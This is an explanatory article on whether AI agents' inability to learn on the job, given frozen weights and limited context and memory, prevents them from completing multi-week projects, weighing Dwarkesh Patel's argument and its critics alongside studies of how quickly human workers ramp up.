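# Lack of on-the-job learning as a barrier to multi-week AI agent tasks

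## How a deployed agent works and what it keeps from its work

On-the-job learning is getting better at a job by doing it, such as by finding out how a company tests its software, which client wants to see drafts early, or why an approach failed last month. People do this routinely. An AI agent (a language model that software allows to take actions, such as editing files or running programs) does not learn in the same way. Developers train the model and release it in a fixed form, so a day of work on a project does not change it. Anything the agent picked up has to be stored outside the model. Some researchers think this will stop agents from finishing projects that take a person several weeks, while others think that notes, longer inputs or new training methods will be enough. Understanding this dispute requires knowing what an agent does with its experience, which mostly means knowing where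 the text it reads and writes ends up.

### Weights, training and deployment

A language model processes text as tokens. Addy Osmani's *Context Window* estimates that a token is about three quarters of an English word, so 200,000 tokens are around 150,000 words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model produces a likely next one, software adds it to the sequence, and the process repeats.

The model's output depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly the simple units in its neural network affect the units they connect to. Current frontier models have hundreds of billions of weights, according to the glossary at Third Bit. The weights start out random. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token over a huge body of text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. Developers then adjust them further, for example by rewarding the kinds of answer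 that people prefer.

All of this normally happens before release. After that, the weights stay fixed no matter how many people use the model or what they tell it. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, points out that praising an answer doesn't change the weights. There are decent reasons to keep them fixed. Malicious users could easily corrupt a model that updated on every conversation, and training a network on something new tends to damage its existing abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

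So a deployed model has two sources of information: what training left in the weights, and whatever text it receives now.

### The context window and the harness

The context window is the text, measured in tokens, that a model can take into account at one time, including its own reply. Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, compares it to working memory. The larger Claude models have a window of a million tokens, which Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* equates to about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. Accuracy and recall fall as the window fills.

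A model alone only produces text. The harness is the software that turns it into an agent by running its actions, managing its context and storing its files. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for example to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the result to the prompt and sends everything again. This repeats until the model returns an answer with no tool request, possibly after hundreds of rounds.

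Codex treats every request to the model as self-contained, so it sends the whole conversation history each time. When the agent seems to remember what it did five minutes ago, the model is reading a record of it in that history. Reusing earlier computation reduces the processing needed for each request, but it gives the model no extra information.

### One working day

A session is one continuous run of an agent, starting with an empty context window and lasting until the run ends or is reset. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* simulates a short session in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, using representative rather than measured token counts. The simulation is a reasonable approximation of a morning's work.

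Before the user types anything, the harness loads about 7,850 tokens into the context window. General instructions take up 4,200 of them, a file of project conventions and build commands takes 1,800, and notes the agent wrote in earlier sessions take 680. The rest is small items such as a list of available skills. The notes and whatever people have added to the project file are all that the window contains from previous sessions.

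The person then sends a 45-token request to fix a login bug. The agent reads four files (6,900 tokens in total), searches the code, finds that the program cancels an old credential too early, edits the faulty file, adds a test, runs the test suite and reports back. The exchange has added close to 12,000 tokens to the window. The person typed almost none of them and never saw most of them. At this stage, the repaired code is on disk, and the window still holds every file the agent read, the test output and the reasoning that led to the fix.

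Next the person asks for some research on a related problem, and the agent hands it to a subagent, a separate run of the model with its own context window. The subagent reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns a 420-token result. Only the result enters the main agent's context window, a deliberate choice that saves space. If the subagent noticed something odd and left it out of the result, the main agent will not know.

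The whole walkthrough uses around 22,000 tokens, so one morning of this kind of work fits easily in a 200,000-token window. But at 12,000 tokens per bug, about sixteen bugs would fill that window, and a little over eighty would fill a million-token one. Real work on large files would presumably fill either window after fewer bugs.

When the context window is nearly full, the harness performs compaction, replacing the long context with a shorter summary so the agent can continue. In Anthropic's simulation, the summary is 12% as long as the original conversation. It keeps the user's requests, the main technical ideas, the files involved with important code snippets, the errors and their fixes, and the remaining work. It drops full tool outputs and intermediate reasoning. The harness reloads standing instructions and the agent's saved notes from disk, and a newer version of Anthropic's documentation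 adds that the harness also re-reads up to five recently modified files. Instructions given only early in the conversation may be lost, so Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* advises users to put lasting rules in a file.

When the session ends, the code remains, and so does a transcript of every message and tool result, which the harness writes to a plain text file during the session. A user can reopen the session from that file. By default, though, the next session starts with a fresh context window and none of the earlier conversation. The harness eventually deletes old transcripts.

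The agent's own notes last longer. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code saves four kinds: facts about the user, corrections and approaches the user has confirmed, project decisions and deadlines that the code does not reveal, and pointers to information held elsewhere. It does not save what it could work out again from the code, including debugging fixes. At the start of each session, the harness loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes' index, whichever comes first, and the agent must open the more detailed files itself when it needs them.

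The agent that starts work the next morning has the same weights as before. It finds a repaired login system and a new test, and it may find a note about how this person likes to work. It will probably not find a record of any wrong guesses made before the right one, unless someone gives it the earlier transcript.

### Where experience can stay

An agent's experience can stay in three places.

- **The context window.** Text here affects the model at once and in full detail. A change in behaviour that comes from such text, with the weights unchanged, is in-context learning. It lasts until compaction or the end of the session.
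- **External memory.** This means notes, records or skill files (written procedures for a kind of task) kept outside the model. They can last for years, but they do nothing until the harness or the agent loads them back into the context window, where they compete for space with everything else.
- **The weights.** Knowledge here takes up no room in the window and needs no looking up. Changing it requires further training, which an ordinary deployed agent does not undergo as it works.

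The project itself is also a sort of external memory. A newcomer can learn some of its history from the code, tests and commit messages, although these record what people decided far better than what they tried and dropped.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark from a group publishing as the CLE Team, puts these possibilities into one formula. Let θ stand for the model's weights and s for its stored state, meaning the memories, skills and other information that the harness retains. Let e be the experience available for learning, such as records of tool calls, their results and any feedback. Then for each update, numbered n,

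(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

where U is whatever procedure does the updating. It could be a training run, a program that files away transcripts, or the agent writing itself a note. For a model with frozen weights this becomes

Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ) = (θₙ, sₙ₊₁)

so that only the stored state changes. Say a user mentions that the tests need a database running on the local machine. The remark is e. The agent adds a line to its notes, which turns sₙ into sₙ₊₁, and θ is the same on both sides. The context window has no symbol of its own in this scheme. It is the route by which s reaches the model, and a lesson that was in the window but never made it into s is gone once the session closes.

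In these terms, continual learning means improving through successive experience, while keeping earlier abilities, by changing θ, s or both. An agent whose files persist can resume on Tuesday where it left off on Monday without being any better at the work. *Continual Learning Exam* states that persistent state alone is not evidence of learning.

Not everyone counts notes as learning. Transformer reserves the word for changes to the weights, and so concludes that a model with a database of stored chats "can't actually learn from its mistakes". It compares such a model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. Anthropic's lesson on context uses the same film to explain how written memory works, but there the comparison is meant to reassure. The wider definition is better for the question of multi-week work, because the narrow one assumes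 that notes can't do the job of learning, which is something one can test.

### What counts as a multi-week task

The usual measure of how long a task an agent can manage is its time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by the time skilled humans need, that the agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, developed the measure and describes the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and measures the length of each of those tasks as the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent on each task six times and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the probability of success for each human task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

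A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are those of newcomers, since the people METR timed had little or no prior knowledge of the projects.

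METR publishes the best-known measure of how long a task AI agents can complete, but it warns that its current tasks give unreliable measurements above 16 hours, or two working days. At 40 working hours a week, a two-week task takes 80 hours and a month's work about 160, so METR's chart doesn't directly show an agent's ability to do multi-week work.

A long task in METR's sense is a coherent piece of work that can't easily be split up. METR's example is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people or copies of a model could take one each. Searching ten million words of text for something can be split up in the same way.

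Experience can still help with work that splits into independent tasks. An agent with good notes, like a person, should fix the fiftieth bug in a codebase faster than the first. An agent that starts from nothing on each of fifty unrelated bugs can still fix them all, but more slowly. In the debugging case, however, the agent needs the record of its failed attempts, and much of that record consists of tool outputs and intermediate reasoning, which compaction discards.

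## The argument that agents without on-the-job learning stall on long projects

An agent debugs badly when it has lost the record of what it already tried. Some people think something similar happens on nearly every long project, and that it will stop agents from doing work that takes weeks. The best-known version of this argument comes from Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers. He set it out in June 2025 in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* and developed it in essays in December 2025 and June 2026. (Patel takes AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean something like AI that could fully automate 95% of knowledge work.) Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with him on Patel's podcast, as Transformer reports.

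Patel writes about jobs more than projects, and he doesn't lay his argument out in steps. Applied to multi-week projects, it goes roughly like this:

1. Much of what makes a person good at a long project is what they learn while working on it.
2. A deployed model does not retain what it learns while working.
3. The substitutes (text in the context window, written notes, extra training before release) are too weak to make up for this.
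4. So agents fall further behind people as projects get longer, and beyond some length they get stuck.

Premise 2 is the least controversial, at least for the models on sale now, and the disagreement is mostly about premises 1 and 3. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, from 2026, still describes agents that struggle to absorb their users' preferences and whose learning is mostly stored in text files that the harness loads.

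### Patel's case

Patel's evidence for premise 1 comes from his own work. His video editors became very good by noticing small things, such as what the audience responds to and what kind of material excites him, without anyone designing a training course for each part of the job. He also spent over a hundred hours building language-model tools for tasks like tidying transcripts and picking clips to post online. These short tasks turn text into text, so they should suit a language model about as well as any task does. He rated the results five out of ten. The tools didn't improve with use because he could only keep rewording their instructions, so he still hired a person to rewrite transcripts.

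Patel supports premise 3 with an analogy to teaching the saxophone. A student gets one attempt and is sent away at her first mistake. The teacher then writes instructions for the next student, who reads them and tries to play Charlie Parker. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the instructions got, and Patel thinks teaching a model through its prompt is much the same. The analogy is a bit unfair, since playing an instrument is a physical skill and most office work isn't. His example from writing is better. When he drafted an essay with a model, its first few paragraphs were bad, so he rewrote them and showed it his versions. After about four paragraphs its suggestions became good, but it lost its grasp of his style when the session ended.

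He doesn't think summaries solve this. Claude Code would often undo an optimisation they had worked hard to find together, because the summary left out the reason for it. He expects the problem to be worse outside software engineering, where less of the work is text. He therefore concedes that it is milder in software, which is probably where people most often give agents long projects.

Timothy B. Lee, in *I don't think we are close to "AI scientists"*, gives a text-only example of knowledge that is hard to write down. He pasted part of an unpublished essay into ChatGPT, and after nine paragraphs it identified him as the author. When he asked how, it couldn't point to any particular phrase or habit. Models build up this implicit knowledge during training, and Lee thinks they can't reliably build more of it during use. He seems right that explanations lose a lot, but notes can also contain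 examples. Patel could have saved his rewritten paragraphs to a file and loaded them at the start of the next session, which would probably have recovered a good part of what the model had picked up.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel discusses how AI companies train specific skills into models instead of having them learn on the job. The companies build reinforcement learning (RL) environments, where a model attempts a task, software scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. These environments teach skills such as navigating a web browser or building financial models in Excel. Patel calls this "pre-baking" skills and thinks it is a bad sign. He argues that it is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, since people don't rehearse every program they might ever need, and that if models won't learn this way soon, AGI isn't close.

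One answer is that teaching a model a skill once, in training, costs less than having it learn the skill again for each customer. Patel agrees about common tools such as browsers, but he thinks most jobs depend heavily on skills specific to one company. He gives the example of a biologist he met at dinner, whose work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table called this a textbook image-classification problem that would be easy to train for. Patel replies that the training would have to suit the way that one lab prepares its slides, and that somebody would then have to build another training process for the next small task. He doesn't think this would be worth the expense.

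Readers of the essay found two gaps in the pre-baking argument. A company might pre-bake skills because customers will pay for them soon, whatever it expects models to learn later. And practice in enough different environments might teach models how to learn. The reader who suggested this proposed testing whether models trained in more environments pick up unfamiliar tasks faster once deployed, without further training. If they do, pre-baking is a step towards on-the-job learning and is evidence against Patel's argument.

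Patel's June 2026 essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, explains why he thinks pre-baking can't cover everything. To improve a model's coding, a company can copy a software project a thousand times, set a thousand agents to work on the same missing feature, and score every attempt. Patel calls such work "grindable", and he thinks grindability matters as much as having a result that software can check. It is easy to check whether an agent has ordered the right item from a shop, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents trying the same checkout. Companies can build imitation websites for practice, though this currently takes a lot of labour. He gives this as one reason agents improved more slowly at using ordinary websites and applications than at coding, and he expects it to matter less once agents can build the imitations themselves.

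Winning court cases, building a business and running an election campaign are harder to practise. Results may take months or years, and nobody can rerun the events a thousand times with small changes to see which decision helped. A learner in these fields has to get a lot out of a few attempts, an ability called sample efficiency. Patel thinks models are very bad at it during training. In a companion essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he estimates that a person meets about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. That is roughly fifty thousand to a million times as many. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed reach a similar conclusion by a different argument in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. They argue that the world is so much more complex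 than any simulator that an agent has to keep updating its picture of the world.

Models could get the experience they lack from deployment, where they work in real organisations and make real mistakes. Patel estimates that 30 to 50% of an AI company's compute goes to running models for users, and that this does almost nothing to improve the models. He compares the model to a brilliant graduate student who has never been allowed to do an internship. This is a good argument that companies are wasting valuable experience, but it bears less directly on long projects, because an agent could finish a six-week project without passing anything on to the next one.

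### When would a person overtake an agent?

The premises imply that people gain on agents over time, but not when a person would get ahead. A simple model with invented numbers helps illustrate the timing.

Let an experienced person produce 1 unit of work per week. A newcomer's rate after t weeks is

r(t) = 1 − (1 − r₀)e^(−t/τ)

where r₀ is the newcomer's starting rate and τ sets how long the learning takes (after τ weeks, the newcomer has closed about 63% of the initial gap). Take r₀ = 0.3 and τ = 6 weeks. The agent works at a constant 0.6, so it starts out twice as productive as the person and never improves. Adding up the output over T weeks gives

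person: P(T) = T − (1 − r₀)τ(1 − e^(−T/τ)) = T − 4.2(1 − e^(−T/6))

agent: A(T) = 0.6T

| Weeks worked | Person's total | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 7.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 12 | 8.4 | 7.2 |
| 26 | 21.9 | 15.6 |

The person becomes faster than the agent after about 3.4 weeks, but doesn't catch up in total work done until about 7.5 weeks. On these numbers, an agent is a better choice than a person for a one-month project but a worse one for a three-month project.

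The crossover depends heavily on the agent's rate. It moves to about 20 weeks at a rate of 0.8 and about 42 at 0.9. If the agent's rate is 1 or more, the person never overtakes it, because the person's rate approaches 1 without reaching it. So the argument also assumes that an agent which learns nothing works more slowly than an experienced person. That isn't obvious, since agents are often several times faster on the tasks they do complete. The crossover is also proportional to τ, so if a job takes twice as long to learn, the agent stays ahead for twice as long. How quickly real people get up to speed is an empirical question, and the six weeks used here is only an illustration.

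The model's biggest omission is work that nobody can do without the missing knowledge, because it only accounts for knowledge gaps that slow work down. Suppose the last 2 units of an 8-unit project depend on something the agent can't retain, such as why three earlier designs failed. An agent that completes 2 units a week finishes the first 6 in three weeks but never completes the project, while the person finishes it in nearly 12 weeks. The agent has stalled rather than fallen behind, and working faster wouldn't help. The argument for stalling therefore depends on how often long projects contain such tasks, and Patel's essays give examples rather than a count.

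The model also keeps the agent's rate constant, but good notes could raise it during a project and outdated ones could lower it.

### Replies to the argument

In a reply to Patel's first essay, Ryan Greenblatt (2025), a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agrees that learning on the job is very useful but thinks that something else limits AI on many, and probably most, useful tasks. This denies premise 1 for those tasks, or at least denies that missing knowledge is what currently holds agents back. His example was software engineering, where he said agents failed to match a person working for three hours, usually because they were confused or bad at acting as agents. In an interview with Patel, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, listed the lack of continual learning among agents' shortcomings, alongside insufficient intelligence and poor computer use.

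Agents have improved a great deal since Greenblatt wrote, and his three-hour figure is out of date. That improvement could support either side of the argument. Fixing the agent's other faults may push its rate past 1, so that the person never catches up, or it may leave the lack of on-the-job learning as the main limit. The growth in METR's time horizons doesn't settle the question, because METR mostly compares agents with people who are new to the project.

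Greenblatt also denies premise 3 because he thinks the gap between models and people is one of degree. He thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and that RL could do much the same thing to a model's weights. Models are currently worse than people at judging their own work reliably and learn less from each attempt, but they are improving at both. He thinks ordinary fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) with a bit of RL would probably already be enough for Patel's transcripts and clips, but that nobody has made this easy to use. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, thinks written memory or a LoRA (a small set of extra weights trained on top of a frozen model) could handle preferences, though neither would bring radical changes.

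Is it really a difference of degree? Patel's companion essay contains a reason to doubt it, based on the scaling laws in DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper. These give a model's prediction error, or loss, as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, E is the error that no amount of scaling removes, and the rest are fitted constants. The terms for size and data are separate. If a developer has split its compute between them in the best way, the fitted exponents (α = 0.34, β = 0.28) make the size term about 0.8 times the data term. An infinitely large model would remove the size term altogether, so the data term could grow by a factor of 1.8 with the loss unchanged. That allows about 8.5 times less data, which Patel rounds to ten. Since he puts people thousands to millions of times ahead, he concludes that they are on a different curve.

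Commenters on the essay objected that loss is a poor measure of learning ability. They argued that people would do badly at predicting the next token, and that a small drop in loss might greatly improve how quickly a model learns new tasks. This seems right, but a model can improve and still learn too slowly for a particular project. If a model needs a thousand examples of a client's reactions to learn the client's taste, and the project provides ten, it will not learn in time. A successor that needs only a hundred would also fall short.

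Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* accepts that today's methods need a huge amount of data, but argues that AI systems will automate AI research and then invent a learning method that needs far less. Patel had already answered this in December 2025, comparing it to the old joke about losing money on every sale and making it up in volume. He finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn will solve a problem that people have worked on without success for most of a century. That would be surprising but not contradictory, since an inefficient search can still find an efficient design. Either way, Forethought's reply doesn't rebut the argument as it applies to agents that use current methods.

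Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, rejects the comparison with people. In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* (2025) he argues that AI developers are no longer trying to imitate human intelligence and are instead improving the systems they have as fast as they can. He expects language-model systems to learn continually, but through more context, more compute and better tools rather than the way people do. He told a reader that developers don't have to update the weights because models can learn in context. So Lambert accepts premise 2 and denies premise 3. His evidence is fairly thin, mainly improvements in ChatGPT's memory feature and an expectation that scaling will do the rest. Another reader compared such memory to an amnesiac relying on a very long diary. Lambert conceded that the AI Patel wants would be better, but asked whether this is relevant if it is twenty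 years away.

By June 2026, Lambert and Patel were arguing partly about research strategy. Lambert called the focus on continual learning a bad career strategy, like working on your weaknesses instead of your strengths. Patel agreed that companies should keep scaling what works, but said the differences between models and people still show what remains to be solved before AGI. Both could be right about strategy, and we still wouldn't know whether an agent can finish a six-week project.

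Patel himself sets out, on behalf of the optimists, the reply that bears most directly on long projects. Training is very inefficient, but a company pays for it once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. The important thing is how well the model learns within a session, and this has been improving. Employers often say that a new employee isn't worth the cost until six months in. If six months of experience could fit in the context window, nobody would need to update the weights. This reply accepts that the weights stay frozen but denies premise 3. Whether six months would fit, and whether a model could use it all, are separate technical questions.

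In response, Patel recalls Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, telling him that a model's performance may degrade if developers train it on short contexts and then run it on long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that practice on short tasks may not carry over to long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into it. He also thinks that an ever-growing store of context can't scale, and that people generalise well partly because they compress what they learn. *You can’t imitation learn how to continual learn* also argues that a larger context window won't supply the right idea if that idea lies outside the range of hypotheses a model can consider.

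These answers are stronger for an agent meant to work at a company for ten years, where ever-growing stored context is a problem, than for one working on a six-week project. The project produces only six weeks of context, and most projects of that length don't require an idea foreign to everything in the model's training. For such projects, premise 3 depends on whether the context window and the agent's notes can preserve a few weeks of experience well enough.

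## What people learn on a job, and how fast

The argument that agents will stall assumes that people get much better at a project over the weeks they spend on it. It depends on how much they improve and how soon. If a newcomer reached full speed in a fortnight, an agent that learned nothing would be at little disadvantage. The argument also depends on what the newcomer learns. An agent can read a file of facts about a project, but a file can't convey a manual skill like a surgeon's.

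### The shape of a learning curve

Psychologists have mostly studied practice by asking people to repeat a simple task many times and timing them. People speed up a lot at first and then by less and less. Two formulas have long competed to describe this. Let T(n) be the time a person takes on the nth attempt, A the time that no amount of practice gets below, and B the extra time they need on the first attempt. The power law is

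T(n) = A + B·n^(−β)

and the exponential law is

T(n) = A + B·e^(−α(n−1))

where β and α set how fast the person learns. Under the exponential law, every attempt removes the same proportion of the extra time that remains. Under the power law that proportion shrinks with practice (it is about β/n), so the person goes on improving for a very long time, but ever more slowly.

Say a task takes 30 minutes at first and never less than 10, so A = 10 and B = 20. With α = 0.1, an exponential learner needs about 18 minutes on the tenth attempt and 10.1 on the fiftieth. With β = 0.5, a power-law learner needs about 16 minutes on the tenth attempt, 12.8 on the fiftieth, and 10.9 on the five-hundredth.

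Psychologists at first favoured the power law. Evans, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Refining the Law of Practice*, explain that it was a by-product of averaging over many people, and that an exponential curve fits individuals better. Suppose two people start equally far from their best times, and one halves that gap every week while the other halves it every four weeks. Their average gap shrinks by 33% in the first week, but by only about 18% a week between the fourth and eighth weeks, because by then the slow learner accounts for nearly all of it. The average gap therefore shrinks at a slowing rate, as in a power law, even though each person closes the same proportion of their own gap every week.

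Both laws also assume that the speed-up slows steadily from the first attempt, and sometimes it clearly doesn't. In most kinds of experiment, the results in *Refining the Law of Practice* support a delayed exponential, in which people improve slowly for a while before the exponential takes hold. One way to write such a curve is

T(n) = A + B·(1 + d) / (d + e^(α(n−1)))

where d sets how long the delay lasts, and d = 0 gives the ordinary exponential again. With d = 4, the person begins by closing the gap at a fifth of the proportional rate they eventually reach.

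The hypothetical newcomer who overtook an agent after 7.5 weeks was assumed to learn exponentially, which looks reasonable. An exponential curve slightly favors the agent, because it limits how far ahead a person can get by repeating the same work. A delay would also favor the agent, since the person would take longer to catch up. But these findings are about single tasks, and a job consists of many. A newcomer learns different things at different speeds, so their overall progress should look something like the average of the two learners above, with quick gains followed by a long period of slower ones.

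### How quickly workers reach full speed

Some of the cleanest data on real jobs come from windshield installers. In *Tenure and Output*, Shaw and Lazear (2007) followed 1,225 installers from the month they started at Safelite, then the largest fitter of car glass in the United States, using data from January 1994 to July 1995. An installer typically drives to the customer and replaces the windshield alone, and the company recorded how many each person fitted (about three a day on average), so each person's output is easy to measure.

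The study compared each worker's performance with the same worker's later performance. Weak workers tend to leave, so comparing averages across all workers would overstate learning and make the early part of the learning curve more than 50% steeper.

Safelite was switching from hourly pay to pay per windshield at the time, and the two groups of recruits had somewhat different curves. Converting Shaw and Lazear's regression estimates into percentages of the same workers' later output gives:

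| Month on the job | Joined on hourly pay | Joined on pay per windshield |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 65% |
| 2 | 76% | 87% |
| 3 | 85% | 91% |
| 4 | 91% | 95% |
| 5 | 94% | 99% |
| 6 | 95% | 103% |

Installers closed most of the gap within about four months. An alternative estimate that splits workers by their current pay plan gives an average gain of 53% over the first year.

The monthly figures can replace some of the invented numbers in the comparison between a person and an agent. A rough exponential fit to the first four months gives a learning time τ of around eight weeks for the hourly group and seven for the other, compared with the invented value of six. The fit also implies that an hourly recruit starts at slightly under half of full output, which is higher than the 0.3 in the earlier example. An installer like this would overtake an agent with a constant rate of 0.6, which is still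 an invented number, after about five and a half weeks.

These numbers may not carry over to other work. Shaw and Lazear think that simple jobs like this one have steeper and shorter learning curves than complex ones, which is probably right when the comparison is with legal work or software. They also point out that the curve may partly reflect effort. Experienced installers who moved from hourly pay to pay per windshield became about 18% more productive, presumably without learning anything, so recruits may have improved partly by trying harder. The curve also varies a lot between people. Installers who left within six months started well behind those who stayed and learned more slowly.

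The economist Andrew Weiss found a similar pattern among newly hired production workers. They improved a lot in their first few months, but he saw no noticeable improvement in workers who had been there for more than six months.

Software development is closer to the work people give agents. *Ramp-up Journey of New Hires* (Rastogi, Thummalapenta and colleagues, 2017) studied new developers in eight product groups at Microsoft, including Windows, Office and Azure, using records of check-ins, the changes developers submit to the shared code. It defines ramp-up time as how long a new hire takes to match the median existing employee, measured separately for the number of check-ins, lines changed and files changed.

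Rastogi and colleagues hid the unit of time for confidentiality, so their results don't show how many months ramp-up took. They write in their summary that new hires often take "several weeks", and in their introduction that it takes weeks or months. New hires matched their colleagues first on check-ins, then on lines and last on files. As a share of the longest ramp-up in any group, the medians were 32–45% for check-ins, 45–81% for lines and 68–100% for files. New hires took roughly twice as long to match their colleagues in how much of the code they worked across as in how often they submitted changes. Rastogi and colleagues explain that a change to several files requires a broader understanding of the task.

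This is about what one would expect if people learn different parts of a job at different speeds. It also means that estimates of ramp-up time depend heavily on the measure. None of these counts is a good guide to quality, and a developer who makes many tiny changes would score well on the first.

Getting a newcomer up to speed also takes other people's time. Rastogi and colleagues cite Fred Brooks's *The Mythical Man-Month*, a classic book on software projects, for the point that adding people to a project lowers its productivity in the short term. The newcomer needs teaching, and a bigger team has more people to keep informed. Growing a team from five people to eight raises the number of pairs who might need to talk from 10 to 28. A manager who adds three people to a six-week project may therefore get very little work out of them before it ends. The same problem might arise with agents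 if a person has to brief them for each new session, though a written briefing takes much less time to reuse than to write.

### Does a new employee need six months?

Patel's version of the optimists' case mentions employers who say a new employee isn't worth the cost until six months in. The studies above suggest that people become useful sooner than that, so they don't support the idea that an agent needs to hold six months of experience to compete with them. In their first month, Safelite's recruits already produced more than half as much as they later did per month. Weiss's production workers stopped learning at roughly six months, and they must have been useful long before then.

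The employers may still be right, because "worth the cost" is a different question from how fast people learn. Suppose the newcomer from the earlier example (r₀ = 0.3, τ = 6 weeks) costs c per week to employ, and colleagues spend M on training them, with both measured in units of an experienced worker's weekly output. The employer breaks even after T weeks, where

T − 4.2(1 − e^(−T/6)) = cT + M

The left-hand side is the newcomer's total output so far. Let M be one week of output. Then the break-even point depends on c as follows:

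| Weekly cost (c) | Weeks to break even |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 26 |
| 0.9 | 52 |

The newcomer learns equally fast in all three cases and reaches 90% of full speed in under 12 weeks. If an experienced worker produces only slightly more than they cost, the early losses take a long time to recover. So an employer can truthfully report a six-month break-even for a job that takes three months to learn.

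Most of the improvement probably comes well before six months, at least in simple jobs, so the six-month figure is a weaker measure of how much experience an agent needs to keep. But it also means that a person on a six-week project is improving quickly the whole time, which is when an agent that retains nothing would fall behind the most.

### Context, skill and preferences

So far "learning" has meant getting faster, whatever the cause. It helps to separate three things that a newcomer picks up.

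- **Context** is facts about this codebase, client or team, such as which supplier delivers late. (This is the everyday sense of the word. It may or may not be in a model's context window.)
- **Skill** is ability that practice builds and that a person can take to another job, such as finding the cause of a software fault.
- **Preferences** are what particular people want, such as a manager who likes bad news early.

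A rough way to distinguish the kinds of things people learn on a job is to ask what would still apply if circumstances changed. Skills carry over to a new company. Facts about the codebase stay true if the manager leaves, but her preferences no longer apply.

The distinction between context and skill matters because people can often write context down. A person reading 240 words a minute needs about seven hours to read 100,000 words of project documents. A model with a 200,000-token window could take them in, at around 133,000 tokens, within minutes, although its recall may be worse with so much text. As Patel argued, nobody can pass on the skill of playing the saxophone this way. But training has already given agents a great deal of general skill. An agent that joins a project knows the programming language but usually lacks the context, which is easier to supply.

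If the agent in the earlier arithmetic works at 0.6 of an experienced person's rate, and half of the shortfall is missing context that good notes could provide, the notes raise its rate to 0.8. A person then needs about 20 weeks to overtake it, up from 7.5. If only a tenth of the shortfall is missing context, the notes barely help. The dispute over whether notes can substitute for learning is largely about how much of the shortfall is missing context.

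The three categories are a bit too neat, though, because they don't separate whether knowledge is useful elsewhere from whether anyone can write it down. Skills usually transfer and are hard to write down, while context is usually specific to the job and easy to record. Patel's biologist is an exception, because her judgement about her slides is specific to the lab but came from practice, and a paragraph of instructions probably wouldn't convey it.

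Economists have mostly studied whether the knowledge people gain on a job is useful elsewhere. Whether an agent can acquire that knowledge depends more on whether people can write it down, so the economists' results should be applied to agents with some care.

### Does the learning stay with the worker?

Some heart surgeons operate at more than one hospital, which helps researchers separate skill from local knowledge. Huckman and Pisano (2006), in *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, found that a surgeon's patients at a given hospital did better when the surgeon had recently operated more often there. Recent operations at other hospitals made no significant difference.

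This is surprising because cardiac surgery seems like a clear example of portable skill. Most of these surgeons had presumably practised for years, so another fifty operations would teach them little about sewing arteries but could still teach them a lot about a hospital's nurses and equipment. The result therefore probably reflects what experienced people gain from extra weeks of work more than what made them good in the first place. That is the more relevant comparison here, because a company that wants a six-week project done would also hire somebody competent.

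*Single Versus Multi-Center Surgeons' Risk-Adjusted Coronary Artery Bypass Graft Procedural Outcomes* finds a similar pattern in a much larger dataset of more than 540,000 non-emergency, first-time bypass operations. For each group of surgeons, it divides the number of deaths by the number expected from the patients' condition. Surgeons who worked at several hospitals had a ratio of 1.01 at their main hospital and 1.17 at the others, which is about 16% higher. Surgeons who worked at a single hospital had a ratio of 0.97. Lack of familiarity could explain the difference, but the secondary hospitals might also have worse results whoever operates. Huckman and Pisano's comparison is better on this point because it looks at how much recent practice a surgeon had at each hospital.

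Neither result shows whether anyone could have written down the local knowledge. A surgeon may work better with a familiar team because of many small adjustments that nobody could list.

*Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2012) uses records of several hundred operations on each of the nearly 200,000 cars that one plant assembled over a year. The plant had just redesigned the car and reorganised its assembly line, so nearly everyone was starting again. In the first weeks of production, the average car had about 70 defects. Eight weeks later, that average had fallen by more than 80%.

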